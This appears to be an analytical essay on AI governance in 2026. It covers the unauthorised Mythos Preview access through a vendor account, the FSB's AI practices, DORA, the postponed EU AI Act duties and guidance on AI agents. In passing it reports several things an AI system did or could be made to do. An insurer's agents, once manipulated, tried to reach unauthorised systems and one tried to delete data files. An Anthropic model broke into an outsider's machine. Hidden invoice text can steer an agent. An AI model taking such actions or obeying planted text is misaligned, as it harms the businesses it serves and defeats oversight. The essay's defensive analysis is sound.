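Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to do so when the order came, American users would have kept the models while their foreign colleagues lost them. A company employing both would then have needed a fallback for only some of its staff.

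### Testing the control on the Mythos access

An inventory of the models people could reach from each vendor environment could have prevented the Mythos access if somebody had checked it before the launch. Anthropic could then have removed Mythos Preview from the vendor environment involved or restricted it to named evaluators. A list of only each vendor's name, services and last audit date would not have helped.

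A practical test would have been even better. Somebody at Anthropic could have logged in with an ordinary contractor's account, entered the new model's name and seen whether it responded. An annual check in January could not have tested a model added to the environment later, so a new check would have been needed when a restricted model arrived.

Removing the contractor's access promptly would have worked only if the contractor no longer needed the account. Bloomberg describes contract work and permission to use Anthropic's models, but does not report whether the assignment was still running on 7 April. If it was, the contractor was still supposed to have access.

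A bill of materials would not have helped against the group, since nobody doubted who had made Mythos Preview or which version it was. With one, Mercor might have found the poisoned LiteLLM package sooner. But the attackers could still have taken data before then, and the group had other ways of learning how Anthropic named its models.

Most contract terms would have applied only after the group gained access. A clause requiring the vendor to report incidents does not help until the vendor knows of one. A right to audit helps only if Anthropic uses it, and damages cannot undo two weeks of access. A ban on sharing accounts or using unassigned models might have discouraged the contractor, but the group evidently already knew it was not supposed to have Mythos Preview.

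## What regulators expect of companies that use AI

A small customer can rarely change its supplier's contract, but regulators can require some terms by law. Stone expects regulators to act soon, and cites the Financial Stability Board's talks with Anthropic as a sign of how quickly their expectations are forming and how little time companies have to prepare. Regulators have published a lot of advice in 2026, but in July the European Union postponed the most important new legal duties for companies that use AI.

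### Why financial regulators were alarmed

In mid-April, finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Most had expected to discuss the war in the Middle East, private credit and government debt, but Mythos Preview dominated the talks, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn*. Banks rely on a lot of old software, and officials feared what attackers could do with a model that can string several flaws together on its own.

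Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said there was no governance framework for such models. Andrew Bailey, who runs the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), wondered when regulators should write one. He said that regulators who act too early may miss the target and distort the technology's development, but that if they act too late, "things can get out of control".

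None of this was a reaction to the Mythos access. Bailey spoke about the model at Columbia University on 15 April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*. The Discord group had been using it for about a week by then, but Bloomberg did not reveal that outsiders were using it until six days later. In the week of Bailey's speech, some European regulators complained that they could not test the model and judge the danger for themselves.

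On 18 May, Palyekar and Parashuraman of Reuters, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic would brief the FSB, at Bailey's request, on the weaknesses that Mythos Preview had found in the financial system. The FSB coordinates the work of financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Stone treats these talks as evidence about AI governance, but they concerned how banks could protect themselves from attackers using a model like this, not how banks should control their own agents.

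On 31 August, the FSB published a letter in which Bailey returned to the subject, writing to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies. He called on authorities to prioritise supporting the safe and responsible release and deployment of models, according to the FSB's summary (2026).

The letter goes into more detail about financial firms. Regulation Tomorrow lists better management of software flaws, better incident response, and the ability to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning computers with nothing installed on them. Bailey also wants firms to prepare for disruption that hits many of them at once, ABA Banking Journal (2026) reported. An attack on one widely used technology provider could cause such disruption, according to PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*.

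These requests fit Marcus's argument about repairing flaws faster much better than they fit Stone's. A bank could do all of this and still run an agent with far too many permissions. The request to authorities about how companies release models is the most closely related to the Mythos access, but the FSB's summary does not mention that episode.

### The FSB's advice on using AI

The FSB also has advice for financial firms that use AI, which is closer to what Stone had in mind. It published a draft on 10 June and the final version on 15 October. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists the 12 practices the FSB recommends. Four concern the whole organisation, such as oversight by senior leaders, and eight concern individual AI systems, from choosing a model to monitoring it.

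The list includes some form of three of Stone's four controls: records of AI use, human oversight and supplier management. None of the 12 headings mentions identity or permissions, although the practice on cyber security could cover them. The omission is strange because one of the FSB's own case studies shows why permissions matter. A large life insurer found during testing that its agents could be manipulated and try to access systems they weren't authorized to use. One agent tried to delete data files.

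Firms don't have to follow the advice. The FSB's draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes the practices as a menu, not an international standard, and says that small firms and low-risk uses may need only some of them. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not develop the practices to address the risks of the most advanced models, though some of them would help.

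The FSB's practices are voluntary, but Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that they will probably influence how supervisors examine financial firms, and recommends that firms compare their own governance with them now. The prediction is plausible because many of those supervisors belong to the FSB. Basar's *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (2026) reports that AI will remain an important part of the FSB's agenda next year. The FSB first assessed the effects of AI on financial stability in 2017, earlier than Stone's article suggests, and updated that work in 2024.

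### What EU law already requires of banks

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) imposes binding duties on banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies in the European Union. It has applied since 17 January 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *DORA*, more than a year before Mythos Preview. It covers every kind of technology, and a company that supplies a bank with an AI model over the internet is a technology supplier like any other.

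Under Article 28, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, a financial firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for meeting its legal obligations. If a bank's AI agent breaks lending rules, the bank is still responsible, even if another company supplied the model.

*Article 30 Key contractual provisions*, on Springlex, requires a written contract that allocates both sides' rights and obligations and describes every service. If a service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also let the bank and its regulator inspect and audit the supplier. The Dutch markets regulator AFM explains that, for such functions, firms also need a plan for leaving the supplier if it fails, gets worse or ends the service early. A bank with a good exit plan would have been better prepared for the government order that shut off Fable 5 in June.

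DORA therefore gives banks some of the terms that the wholesaler could not get. Anthropic's standard terms include no right to audit, but a bank that wanted to use Claude for critical work would have to obtain one. Smaller customers may benefit indirectly. If the wholesaler's software seller also serves banks, it has probably already had to accept audits and might agree to share the results with other customers.

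Article 9 of DORA requires financial firms to limit access to their systems and data to what is needed for approved work, which is close to least privilege. European authorities can also supervise the most important suppliers directly. François-Louis Michaud, the head of the European Banking Authority, said in April that the authority had been hiring more cyber security specialists since gaining this power.

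However, DORA would have had little effect on the Mythos access, because the vendor whose environment the group used was working for Anthropic, not for a bank. A bank using Claude might never have learned that this vendor existed.

### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act covers companies in every industry. It places most duties on "providers", which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and fewer on "deployers", which use them at work. The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. These include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. That list would cover an agent that ranked job applicants, but not the wholesaler's invoice agent.

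The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out what the deployer of a high-risk system has to do:

- It must use the system according to the provider's instructions.
- It must put people in charge of oversight who have the competence, training and authority to do it.
- It must monitor the system, suspend its use if there is reason to think it may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and report serious incidents immediately.
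- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, "to the extent such logs are under their control".
- It must tell employees before using the system at work, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them.

A bank satisfies the general monitoring duty by following the governance rules it already has under financial law. A smaller company that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is lower. A wholesaler with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined up to €600,000.

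The duty to keep logs covers only those a company controls, which leaves a gap. If the seller of the hiring agent holds all the logs, the wholesaler may have none it must keep. The model provider may not have the records either, since Anthropic keeps them for 30 days by default for its most capable models. If an applicant complains after three months, the wholesaler might have no record of what the agent did, even though it broke no rule.

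Article 26 was supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and changed the dates as follows.

| Kind of high-risk system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems, such as one that ranks job applicants | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

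The EU explained that the authorities and technical standards needed for the high-risk rules were late. Companies would have had to comply before anyone had told them in detail how. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also names the standards as one of the main difficulties.

Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption covers a type of system, including copies sold later. If the seller first offered its hiring agent in Europe in November 2027, the wholesaler could start using the same version in 2029 without any of the duties in Article 26. Sellers update AI products so often that many will lose the exemption if a new model counts as a significant change in design.

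Ordinary companies that use AI in the EU must already help their staff learn enough about AI to work with it. The July law softened this duty, so companies no longer have to ensure that anyone reaches a particular level. A short course teaching Maria how hidden text in an invoice can mislead the agent would be a sensible way to comply. National authorities gained their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, but Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that enforcement can begin only where governments have set those authorities up.

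Under Article 25, a company can also become a provider unintentionally, by changing the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. If the wholesaler also used its invoice agent to sort job applications, it could take on the much longer set of duties that normally falls on a developer. The original supplier would then have to give the wholesaler technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

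Stone advises companies to demand much the same information in their contracts. But a supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The wholesaler should therefore check the list of permitted uses before giving the agent a new job.

### Government guidance on AI agents

The EU agreed both laws before companies were using many AI agents, and governments have since tried to fill the gap with guidance. On 1 May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency published joint advice with their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand (CISA, 2026). The agencies warn organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, according to TechInformed. They recommend starting with low-risk tasks and giving agents more independence later.

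The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) also recommends considering whether an agent is necessary. For repetitive work, simplifying or abolishing the process may be safer. The wholesaler might ask its largest suppliers to send invoices as structured data, with the amount and account number in fixed fields. Ordinary software could process these without a language model, and an instruction in white letters would have no effect on it. The agent would then handle only invoices from suppliers who still send PDFs.

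Reed Smith's *Interagency AI agent guidance* notes that the guidance focuses on groups of agents that work together, each with its own model, tools, permissions and memory. The wholesaler would have such a group if its invoice agent used another agent to check tax numbers. A company with only one simple agent may find parts of the advice excessive.

Singapore's IMDA is more specific about approval, and NIST has said most about identity.

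| Control | Binding EU rules | Voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and access | DORA: financial firms limit access to what approved work needs | Joint guidance: no broad or unrestricted access. NIST: short-lived tokens for one narrow purpose |
| Logs | AI Act, from December 2027: at least six months for high-risk systems | FSB: documentation and records of AI use |
| Approval and oversight | AI Act, from December 2027: trained people with authority over high-risk systems | IMDA: approval of high-stakes or irreversible actions. FSB: oversight in proportion to the risk |
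| Suppliers | DORA: written contracts, audit rights and exit plans for critical functions | FSB: attention to transparency, concentration and continuity |

These documents largely agree with one another and with Stone, but they differ mainly in where they start. The security agencies start with what an agent can access, while the FSB starts with who is responsible for the agent. The security agencies' approach is more useful for the wholesaler, because a company with one agent and one finance department already knows who is responsible.

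### American rules for AI developers

Most American measures of 2026 apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models, not to their business customers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California has had a similar law since January 2026, which gives developers 15 days to report incidents. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

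The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September, is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The wholesaler has no duties under any of these measures, but when it chooses a model, it can read the developer's published safety framework and any audit findings that become public. The state laws are mainly about catastrophes, though, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon. A developer could follow its framework fully while its model continued to follow instructions hidden in invoices.

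Rules for developers can also have unintended effects on their customers. The June export order applied to Anthropic, but its customers lost access to the models. Developers may also pass on some of their regulatory burden through their terms, for example by asking customers for more information about who they are and how they use a model.

Even a developer's duty to report incidents may not cover a case like the Mythos access. California's law was already in force in April, but it treats unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. The Discord group used Mythos Preview without copying the weights, and is not known to have hurt anyone.

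### Whether the rules make companies safer

Stone argues that conversations with regulators go better for companies that can demonstrate their controls before anyone asks. The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the postponement in Europe for a general pause. Starting early is also practical because several of these controls take time. A company that wants six months of logs has to start recording six months beforehand, and one that has never listed its AI systems can't tell which are high-risk.

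Some of the evidence on the other side comes from the EU's own lawmakers, who said in the July law that the AI Act had created a heavier compliance burden than expected and that the original training duty weighed particularly on smaller companies. A rule that is expensive to follow can still improve security. The more serious worry is that companies will spend the money on documents that change nothing in practice.

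IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written before the postponement, describes how this happens. A company asked about human oversight may point to its organisational chart. According to the article, it should instead provide a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority to decide, the events that should make the reviewer step in, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Most medium-sized companies have a record-keeping policy, but many can't show that it covers their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. The author wants companies to comply properly and does not argue against having rules.

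Experience suggests that these controls have limits even when a company complies properly. A deployer could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority, as Article 26 requires, and the reviewer could still approve most dangerous commands. Anthropic's paid testers rejected fewer than one in seven. A deployer could also keep every log for six months without reading any of them. Anthropic had a transcript of its model breaking into an outsider's machine, but about seven months passed before anyone at the company noticed.

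Rules are more likely to improve security when a regulator tests a company's controls as well as reading about them. Under DORA, a supervisor could ask a bank to show that it can run a critical service for a day without its usual supplier. The wholesaler can test its own controls by choosing a payment from five months ago and asking a clerk to find the agent's log entry for it.
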